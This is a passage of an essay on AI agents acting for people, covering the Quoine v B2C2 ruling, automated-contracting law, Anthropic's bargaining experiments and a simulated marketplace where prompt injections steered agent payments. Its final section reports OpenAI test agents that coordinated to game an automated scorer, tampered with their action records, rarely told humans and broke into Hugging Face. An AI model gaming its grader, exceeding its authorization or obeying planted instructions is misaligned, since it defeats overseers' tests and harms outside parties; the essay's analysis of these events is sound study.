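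Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were a mistake. Courts are reluctant to undo a contract when only one side was mistaken, unless the other side knew of the mistake. In an earlier Singapore case, a website listed a $3,854 printer at $66, and the seller escaped the contracts because the buyers knew the price was an error. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other side knew or should have known, but nobody involved knew about the trades on the night of 19 April. If the court looked only at that moment, nobody who traded by program could ever be found to have exploited a mistake.

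The majority therefore considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input would always produce the same output. In a sense, Boonen had already decided how it would behave that night, and the judges could examine his reasons. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the fallback, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, since otherwise a programmer could discover somebody's mistake and leave the program running.

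Boonen passed this test because the trial judge had found that he chose the fallback mainly to keep the program working and protect his firm, and that he thought it unlikely anyone would accept it. The majority accepted that the customers had mistakenly believed they were buying at close to the market price, but held that their mistake was in assuming the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine had asked the judges to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this "wholly artificial", since the parties had chosen to let programs commit them without a final check.

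Commentators had objected to the trial judge's version of this approach because a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake. But as Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, pointed out, this still makes the test very hard for the party claiming a mistake to meet. If the programmer can think of one innocent reason why somebody might accept a ridiculous price, the claim will fail, even if that reason never arises and the actual cause is a blunder that anyone would recognise.

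Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. Here the answer was in B2C2's own email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them shouldn't have to accept every result of an obvious breakdown. He wanted to make the contracts reversible, rather than treat them as if they had never existed, to protect anyone who had bought the bitcoin in good faith. He didn't think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter, because the same absurd trades could happen without anyone being at fault, for example if a mouse ate the cable between the exchange and its pricing program.

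I think the two sides differ most on when a person's choice should count. For the majority, the principals made their choice when they started the programs. Mance would let them choose again when they found out what had happened. His view is fairer to the customers, but it requires enough time to undo the trades. Before Quoine reversed them, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Those sales didn't prevent relief in this case, because nobody had argued that they should. With faster programs and longer chains, though, innocent third parties would often be involved before anyone noticed the trades.

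Another problem with the majority's approach is that it depends on working back from what the program did to what its programmer had in mind. This is much harder with the language-model agents that now bargain for people, since nobody wrote down the price at which such an agent would settle. It is also unclear whether the programmer is the company that trained the model, the firm that built the agent or the customer who typed "get me a good deal". The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for machines that could be said to have a mind of their own, and the appeal judgment is explicitly about deterministic programs.

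### The law of contracts that nobody reviewed

The judges in Singapore disagreed about mistake, but they all accepted that two programs could make a contract. The same principle was already in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that nearly every American state has since adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, for example, has the same wording. An electronic agent is any program that somebody uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it, so the term covers a simple ordering system as well as a language model.

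The drafters give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when certain conditions are met, and a supplier whose computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment. A contract normally requires both sides to intend it, and the drafters find that intention in the programming and use of the machine. They regard the program as a tool, and a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

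Such contracts can still be challenged, because Section 14 leaves their terms to the rest of contract law, including the law of mistake. If the homeowner lived in Ohio and her assistant bought a boiler overnight, she couldn't escape the contract merely because no person had read it, but she could still argue that the seller had deceived her. Section 10 of the Act also gives some protection to an individual who makes a slip when dealing with a program, such as ordering ten boilers instead of one, if the program gave her no chance to correct it. This covers her own slips but not her assistant's, so she may lose the protection by delegating the purchase.

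UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, addresses similar questions in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, courts cannot reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it, although a country can still require human oversight under other laws. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's action is attributed to. Otherwise, it is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

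UNCITRAL's guide suggests factors that can help identify this user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. The user doesn't have to know about the individual steps. The commission considered adding a rule about state of mind, the issue that divided the judges in Quoine, but left the question to the courts.

It did include an optional rule for unexpected actions, which it wrote mainly with unpredictable AI systems in mind. Under Article 8, a party can't rely on what the other side's system did if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other side didn't expect it. This looks closer to Mance's view than to the majority's. Had the rule applied in Singapore, Quoine might have argued that B2C2 knew by 6:15 in the morning that Quoine hadn't expected the trades, and was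 still relying on them. But the article doesn't specify when a party must have that knowledge, and any agreement between the parties overrides it, which might have included the clause that made completed orders irreversible.

Courts seem to have had little occasion so far to apply either text to agents built on language models. In 1999 the American drafters thought it conceivable that programs would one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a company's chatbot, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent and made it pay because its chatbot had misinformed a customer about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This fits the idea of a program as its user's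 tool, but it is not a ruling on how agents form contracts.

The model law has had more influence on people who write contracts. The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules, adopted a set for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that companies could use when their systems deal with each other. It is a draft from May 2026 that the Institute had not yet approved. Written terms will probably settle most of these questions in practice, since both the model law and the majority in Quoine give a lot of weight to what the parties agreed beforehand.

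### Principal in law and principal in fact

When the law attributes a contract to a person, it settles who must honour it, but not who is the principal in fact. The two are often the same person. Profnath's owner would have had to honour a sale and could also correct the price. The mutual fund company was responsible for its order and could have withdrawn the unfilled part.

Quoine's two customers, by contrast, were principals only in law. The contracts and the debt were theirs, but the exchange's software placed the orders without contacting them, at prices they couldn't have known in advance, and in Pulsar's case for far more bitcoin than it owned. They had chosen to trade with borrowed money under rules that allowed forced purchases. That choice matters, but by the night of 19 April it gave them no control over the trades.

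The best argument for attribution is that it gives people a reason to stay in control. A firm that must honour whatever its program agrees to will want price limits, alarms and someone on call at night. If it could disown bad trades, it would have less reason to pay for them, and other firms would be foolish to deal with it. This argument works well for B2C2 or a mutual fund company, which can rewrite their programs, but less well for the homeowner, whose assistant comes from a company that decides how it negotiates and may suddenly change it. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that people now use systems over which they have limited control. It leaves any claim against the provider to other law, so whether the homeowner can recover her money may depend on terms she accepted when she installed the app.

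Attribution doesn't guarantee a human principal even in law. The American Act distinguishes an "individual" from a "person", and a person can be a corporation. This is usually harmless because there are people behind the corporation. But Dan-Cohen's company, which has no workers and owns itself, would still be a person under the Act. If its program sold a boiler to the program of a similar company, the contract could be valid even though neither side had a human principal. The contract might still benefit a human, such as someone living in the building where the boiler was installed.

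## Agents that bargain for people on both sides of a sale

An agent built on a language model can read a car listing, make an offer and argue about the state of the tyres in ordinary sentences, without anyone writing it a pricing rule. When each side has such an agent, the buyer and seller can end up with a deal that neither of them has seen.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market of this kind, which the company ran for a week in December 2025 among 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their sales had earned and minus what their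 agent had spent.

The agents met in Slack, an office chat program. Software called on them in random order, and an agent whose turn had come could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. Nobody could intervene once this had started. The agents didn't ask their users to approve a price, and a user who had been misunderstood in the interview stayed misunderstood. (Anthropic notes that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.)

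The company ran four of these markets side by side. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants learned which it was after answering a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. People then brought in their things and exchanged them.

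The participants began as principals because they had set the goals, but they were out of the loop for the whole week. They couldn't change or stop anything until the trading was over, though Anthropic presumably could have.

### Stronger and weaker agents

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant made between five and six per market. For the same item, an Opus seller also got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

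Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the participants' fondness for Claude can't explain the gap. The price figures cover only completed deals, a weakness the company acknowledges. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the $2.68 reflects its searching rather than its haggling, though someone with Haiku would still be worse off.

Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant the deal was balanced and either end meant it was unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. These averages don't show that individual deals were fair, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average about 4.

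The rankings are better evidence. The survey showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank these. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They may instead have noticed but not cared much, since a few dollars can matter less than whether they got a bike. A sample of 28 could also miss a real preference.

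A principal has every right to change her agent's instructions, replace it or take the job back, but she has no reason to do so until she notices that something is wrong. In an ordinary market, a woman whose agent sells her bike for $38 can't see that a different agent would have got $65 from the same buyer, so she keeps the one she has and perhaps recommends it to a friend. Anthropic could detect the loss only because it ran the market four times and controlled who had which model. A customer can't do that, though a consumer group could do something similar.

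Even noticing might not have been enough, because telling an agent to bargain aggressively ("negotiate hard and lowball at first") had no detectable effect on whether participants' things sold or on what they paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explains nearly all of the difference. Users had much more control over how their agents talked than over how well they bargained. When one employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it kept this up through the sale of a plush dog.

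Other experiments suggest that an agent's bargaining strength can vary with its role and with the rules of the exchange, and a customer would be unlikely to know how. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), which tested older models, found that GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 points as a seller in English, while GPT-3.5 gained less than one. Yet GPT-3.5 did extremely well as a buyer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, buyers' agents running on Gemini 3 Flash took 51.4% of the gains from a deal when the two sides could write to each other and 45.9% when they could exchange only structured offers. Several other models showed no detectable difference.

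She also probably wouldn't know what the agent had said on her behalf. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had models bargain against copies of themselves, sometimes with one side knowing more than the other, and used a language model to rate the honesty of their messages. The models differed widely in honesty but hardly at all in what they gained, so a good price doesn't show whether an agent was truthful. The better-informed side sent more misleading messages but did worse. It conceded more, perhaps because it knew a deal was possible, while the less-informed side often opened with a demand that the other couldn't possibly accept.

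### What the volunteers' enthusiasm is worth

The people in Project Deal were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and traded with colleagues they would see again. Their experience shows that agents can find matches, haggle and close real deals in plain language, with no set procedure. But it is weak evidence of how the public would respond to the service, and weaker evidence of what would happen in a market where a company's agent is trying to get the most out of a customer's. Anthropic says its market wasn't especially competitive. The gap between models could well be wider in a more competitive market.

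The favourable evidence is still worth having. Most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. People often say they would pay for things that they later don't buy, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, so some of the least satisfied may be missing. But they had got rid of things they didn't want and acquired books they had been meaning to read. One agent offered a free day with its user's dog, another agent accepted, and the people and the dog went through with it. (During these talks one of the agents blamed a slow reply on having just moved into a new place. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a human being online.)

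### A second snowboard and nineteen ping-pong balls

When people came to collect their purchases, one man found that his agent had bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent's guess at his taste was, as Anthropic says, "a bit uncanny", but someone can like a snowboard without wanting a second one.

The purchase was still meant for him. The agent was trying to meet his wishes as it understood them, and if he had mentioned the first board, it would presumably have looked for something else. The purchase did him little good, though the seller gained the money and some cupboard space. A chain can fail the person at its end even if it hasn't acquired any other purpose.

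Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, suggests that mistakes of this sort are the main problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could check how well the agent had learned their tastes. The agent put 61% of pairs in the same order as its user. Ten books make 45 pairs, so it got about 27 right, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic thinks this is surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent with this accuracy would still often misjudge what its user wants, as with the second snowboard.

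The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their users. The researchers re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. However, a model that negotiates better but knows just as little about its user may only get a better price for the wrong book.

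An employee called Mikaela told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. It found a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which another employee's agent had advertised as "orbs of possibility", and offered $3. It wrote that the balls were "exactly the kind of delightfully weird thing I'd want". The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". The sale took place in the real market, so the balls changed hands, and Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

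The purchase depended on Mikaela, although it looked like one machine selling something to another for the buyer's own enjoyment. She set the goal and the limit, and no agent would have gone shopping for Claude without her instruction. She apparently wanted to see what Claude would choose, and she found out. Her colleagues also got a good story. Her need kept the chain going, so by that measure the beneficiary was a person.

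Someone could object that a gift is normally for its recipient. If Mikaela had bought a rubber bone for a dog, the dog would be the beneficiary, however much she enjoyed watching it. But the comparison works only if Claude can enjoy things, as a dog can, and the agent's message is poor evidence of that. It had been told to want a present, and the reason it gave repeated a phrase from the seller's advertisement. The same model wrote both messages, and models may favor machine-written text. Even if Claude did have interests, a person would have chosen to serve them with three dollars of her own. It would be different if an agent spent its user's money on itself without being asked, but that didn't happen here.

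### The first offer and the best offer

Project Deal had to rely on people's opinions of their deals, because nobody knows exactly what a used snowboard is worth to somebody else. A simulation can avoid this problem by using fictional people whose valuations are known. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors were Microsoft researchers, simulated a market of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent could search for restaurants, question their agents, receive offers and pay.

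The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = V × F − P

where P is the price and F is 1 if the purchase covers everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't. V is what meeting her request is worth, set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose flautas cost $11 on average, so that V is $22. If the agent pays $10 at a restaurant that has everything, the customer gains $12. If it pays $10 at one without music, she loses $10. (This is harsh, since most people would still eat the flautas.)

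When the researchers handed each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total gain possible for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, although the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

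The agents also strongly tended to take the first offer that arrived. They accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a business a ten- to thirty-fold advantage. Taking the first of several equally good offers does the customer no harm, so the acceptance rates alone don't show how much customers lost. But an agent that stops at the first offer can't know whether the others are better. The researchers suspect that this is partly why a longer list hurts, because the agent contacts more unsuitable businesses and one of them is more likely to answer first.

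If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would do better to spend its money on faster replies than on better food. Each agent would still be working for a customer, and customers would still get dinner, but what customers wanted would have less influence on what restaurants tried to be good at.

The researchers gave some of the businesses dishonest descriptions, with a false mention in the Michelin guide, invented reviews or warnings of food poisoning at their rivals. Other descriptions contained a prompt injection, which is text written as an instruction to the agent reading it, here telling it to choose that restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tricks, but not always the strongest injection.

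All of these models are at least a year old. Newer ones may well ignore these tricks, though cheats will also have newer tricks. The differences between models probably matter more than the exact rates, since they are consistent with Project Deal's results. People with weaker agents lose money to their colleagues in Project Deal and to a dishonest restaurant here, so in both cases the money ends up with a person. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to their agents' mistakes rather than to any aims of the agents' own, and recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions.

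### When cheap bargaining helps people

Bargaining takes time and nerve, so most people do it for a house or a car and otherwise pay the listed price. A homeowner might call three heating firms, but her AI agent could question sixty. Many businesses can also supply things they don't list. Bansal and colleagues point out that finding out about these now takes a phone call, whereas agents could ask each other at almost no cost. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that some companies already buy this way, with agents negotiating supplier contracts while the firms work out how much authority to give them.

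On this view, people lose their role as operators and are better off for it. Hardly anyone would write an advertisement for 19 ping-pong balls, answer questions about them and haggle over $3. If an agent does it, two people become the principals in a deal that otherwise wouldn't have happened. The gain should be largest for people who are worst at bargaining or have the least time for it. This is the best argument that chains of agents extend what people can do, and Project Deal supports it, though only with evidence from one friendly office.

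The case for letting agents bargain for people depends on the bargain being good by the user's own standards, and on her, or somebody acting for her, being able to find out when it isn't. She may be bound by the contract either way. Without such a check, agents could make many bad bargains as easily as good ones, and the people who most needed help with haggling would be the least likely to notice.

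One way to meet the condition is to let people approve the result. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, paired 344 people to negotiate a geography teacher's sale of a web address to a small-business owner. In some pairs, once the two had agreed, a language model interviewed each of them in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The new deals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that neither side had thought of. People in these pairs also rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people in pairs that simply kept their first agreement. Some of that difference may come from the sympathetic interview, which the other pairs didn't get.

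Here a single model served both sides, which may itself be an advantage. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four of their settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. But an agent that serves everybody has to decide whose wishes count when they conflict. Agents for one side face a version of this problem too. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other party.

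Approval also has drawbacks. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, but got better results from one that negotiated for them. Approval is also poorly suited to the small bargains that agents are supposed to make possible. Someone who doesn't think haggling over £20 is worth her time probably won't want to spend time checking the deal either, and checking a week's worth of them would be a chore.

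She could instead rely on proof that the agents had behaved properly, but it has to cover whatever they disagree about. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a sale in which both sides' agents follow the same fairness rule and still fail to agree. Suppose the rule is to split the gain equally, and a boiler costs the supplier £2,000. The supplier's agent estimates that it is worth £4,000 to the homeowner, so it asks for £3,000. Her own agent puts the value at £3,000 and won't go above £2,500. A certificate that the supplier's agent had followed its rule wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about the £4,000 estimate. Evidence for that estimate might help. In Xie's model, sellers can provide too little proof of either kind, because part of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer have to check for themselves.

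## The OpenAI agents that organised around an automated scorer in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises. An automated scorer, a program that grades an agent's work without a person reading it, would determine whether each agent passed. Unlike a bargaining agent, whose user eventually sees what it bought, these agents had no user waiting for the result. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Over five days, about 1,200 of them found each other and organised, mostly to get passing grades from the scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

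The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. They had access to the agents' messages and to their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Here, saying that an agent believed something means that it wrote so in its chain of thought and acted accordingly.

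### Exercises that nobody could do

The exercises came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. An agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had told the agents to use only that weakness and had warned that any other route would fail. But in many of the programs the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. This was an oversight by the benchmark's developers, who put the share of impossible exercises at 30 to 40%. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a narrower count, of exercises that none of the company's models had ever solved: 198 of 898. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other.

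OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with a large enough budget to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that was stuck found that it could leave notes where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this shared board. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files, though most of the agents in the test never found the board.

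Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any exercise without doing it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained a flag, so they could have submitted it and stopped. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to get past this nonexistent check, which didn't improve their scores.

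### Who handed out the work

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much bigger budget. The newcomer soon became the main coordinator. It noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began dividing up the work. It gave agents different ways of getting past the imagined check and appointed owners for neglected projects. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often handed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

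Unlike the homeowner's assistant, the coordinator had no authority to pass on, although its assignments looked like sub-delegation. OpenAI had given it one exercise and no authority over the other agents' exercises. Its assignments worked because other agents accepted them. One possible reason, which a researcher mentioned to the investigators, is that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so a request from another agent may have looked like an instruction.

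The agents also developed customs. They posted HOLD to make others wait and VETO to block a plan, and they named owners for shared files. In one small team, only one agent was supposed to update a certain file. When the file vanished and its owner didn't answer, a teammate with a spare copy wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, saw no veto and replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. Sometimes the procedure was a formality, as when an agent gave others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Some agents ignored holds altogether.

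The attack on Hugging Face had less of a chain of command, and the main coordinator was never central to it. It grew out of a minor search for clues about the scorer. After one agent got a foothold on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning classified for 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, and only 25 had mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. When Cotra described this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ajeya Cotra*, he compared the joiners to people who come across a riot and decide to flip a bus as well.

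### Agents that risked their own exercise

Several of the group's projects required an agent to risk its own result. The group could learn some facts about the scorer only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so a volunteer had to arrange in advance for the others to receive them. Other experiments were likely to ruin the volunteer's exercise permanently. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left.

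An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments, then asked for two more hours. Another agent replied that the result would save hundreds, and ended with "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, "yet continuity and fairness says go", and it seems to have run the experiment. The agent that came up with a different scheme backed out when its turn came, because it put the risk of failing above 10% and thought the others would learn little.

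Many of the agents that volunteered for what they called "sacrifice" thought they had little to lose because they had already failed. They had seen the flag too early, and they expected the scorer to find this in the record and reject anything they submitted afterwards. One such agent, with plenty of budget left, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues also found many agents that shared discoveries or did extra work with no clear benefit to their own exercise, which is better evidence of concern for others. Even so, Cotra told Patel that the altruism "was not absolute", and that the agents would take a loss if it helped the others a lot, but not if it helped them a little.

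People have argued about whether to use such language. Patel wrote that the agents formed several "civilizations", and critics scolded him for drawing attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. A writer at Fortune (2026) agreed that attention should stay on OpenAI but thought the comparison helped people outside the field understand what had happened. Cotra defends such language by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means describing a system as having goals when that helps predict what it will do, as people already do with Microsoft. That seems a good reason to say that the agents wanted to pass, but a much weaker reason to call them a civilization, which suggests a shared way of life that nobody has shown they have.

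### Whom the work was for

Of the 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it. Agents could have several motives, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' records, while 21 mentioned helping their peers. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents wanted both as a way to pass, and an old solution could also show what the scorer had accepted. None of the seven motives that Wijk and colleagues list matches what OpenAI wanted from the test.

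The scorer was therefore the audience for the agents' work, since they shaped what they did around what they thought it would accept. But it couldn't be the beneficiary, because it has no need that a correct flag would meet.

The test did have human beneficiaries, because people at OpenAI wanted to know how well their models could hack. By accident, the impossible exercises set that purpose against the agents' measure of success. An agent that did what OpenAI wanted would have had to report that it couldn't do the exercise, and score nothing. As with Winner's school tests, the measure won. A pass obtained this way would have told OpenAI nothing about the skill that the exercise was supposed to test. (As Patel points out, though, the agents' behaviour outside the exercises was excellent evidence that they could hack.)

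### Regard for people

Cotra told Patel that the investigators had found only "half a dozen" instances in which an agent thought of telling people what was going on, and that none of those agents did. Her number is the top of the published range, which is three to six out of about 1,300 transcripts. The reasons she gave also match the published ones. One agent thought that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user," though by then the agents had internet access and, as Cotra says, could have emailed somebody. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority. These cases are too few to explain much about the other agents, which apparently never considered telling people.

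One agent did think of writing to a person, though not to raise the alarm. It asked the board for consent to send the owner of a private dataset a polite email requesting access. Another agent vetoed the email because approaching a real researcher might be social engineering, or manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent obeyed. The veto was about the only firm rule the group kept on behalf of an outsider, and it may have prevented a message that would have made somebody curious.

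The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that stopped because nobody had authorised an attack on an outside company. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped welcomed the "GO authorization" and carried on. Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes two that called the attack unethical or plainly hacking, and Wijk and colleagues also found one that stayed out entirely.

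The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They tampered with the records of their own actions, but the reasons they gave were always about the scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. There were exceptions, such as an agent that gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description. Cotra finds this general indifference to people one of the most comforting aspects of the incident, but she doesn't expect it to last. The agents got their idea of the scorer from a paper. She thinks that if the paper had described people checking the results, the agents would have planned just as hard to fool them. Her guess would be easy to test.

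OpenAI's staff could have stopped this earlier. One team had seen agents using a previous message board in late May. On 27 June, the company's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents using such a board in an ExploitGym run, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, engineers rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The monitors that watched most of OpenAI's coding agents in ordinary work weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

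The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all eleven of its leading coordinators, stopped at about the same time. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI's staff were the principals throughout, because they had set the exercises and could end the run. But they were out of the loop and, like the seller of the folding bike, didn't know what had gone wrong.

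### Agents reading about agents

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI decided which dates the team could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

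On the second visit, they checked their transcripts against the message board and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. The large joint projects became clear only with the third set, which covered more than 90%. Before that, Cotra said, they couldn't tell whether the talk of holds and vetoes was working coordination or "weird play-acting".

No one could have read all of this in six days, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents often managed layers of sub-agents, and together they wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. People checked samples. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the group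 under investigation look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

About 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators saw no sign that the model was covering for them, but Cotra said this would have been very hard to detect. The investigators could therefore check only part of what their own chain of agents reported. The messages they quote and the rough size of the group are fairly reliable. The tallies of motives are less reliable, because an analysis agent produced them and nobody had time to inspect them in detail.

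The investigation also covered events only up to 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. Platformer points out that OpenAI has said very little about this period.

### A score, a habit or a common purpose

The agents are best described as having followed only the part of their instructions that the scorer would enforce. People had told them to pursue the score, and that explains most of what they did, including the attack. Software has cheated on its tests for at least a decade. But OpenAI had explicitly ruled out routes to the score other than the intended one, and the agents discussed that rule at length while looking for a way around it.

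OpenAI's own explanation is mostly about training. According to CyberScoop, the company described the model behind most of the attack as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI reviewed the training and found that agents had earned rewards after probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that some had learned to leave each other notes without permission. Both behaviours became more common or more serious as training went on. In the July test, agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Cotra argues that training can't have taught the whole plan, because nothing like the Hugging Face attack happened there. The agents must have combined habits from training with new planning. This fits well with the first explanation, since the agents were pursuing the score and their training explains why they went to such lengths for it.

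The most alarming interpretation is that a group of agents was beginning to have purposes of its own. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercise and looked for anything that might help the group. One noticed the change: "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Projects could also continue without the agents that began them. According to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found the old messages by 19 July and completed a project that the earlier agents had failed to finish.

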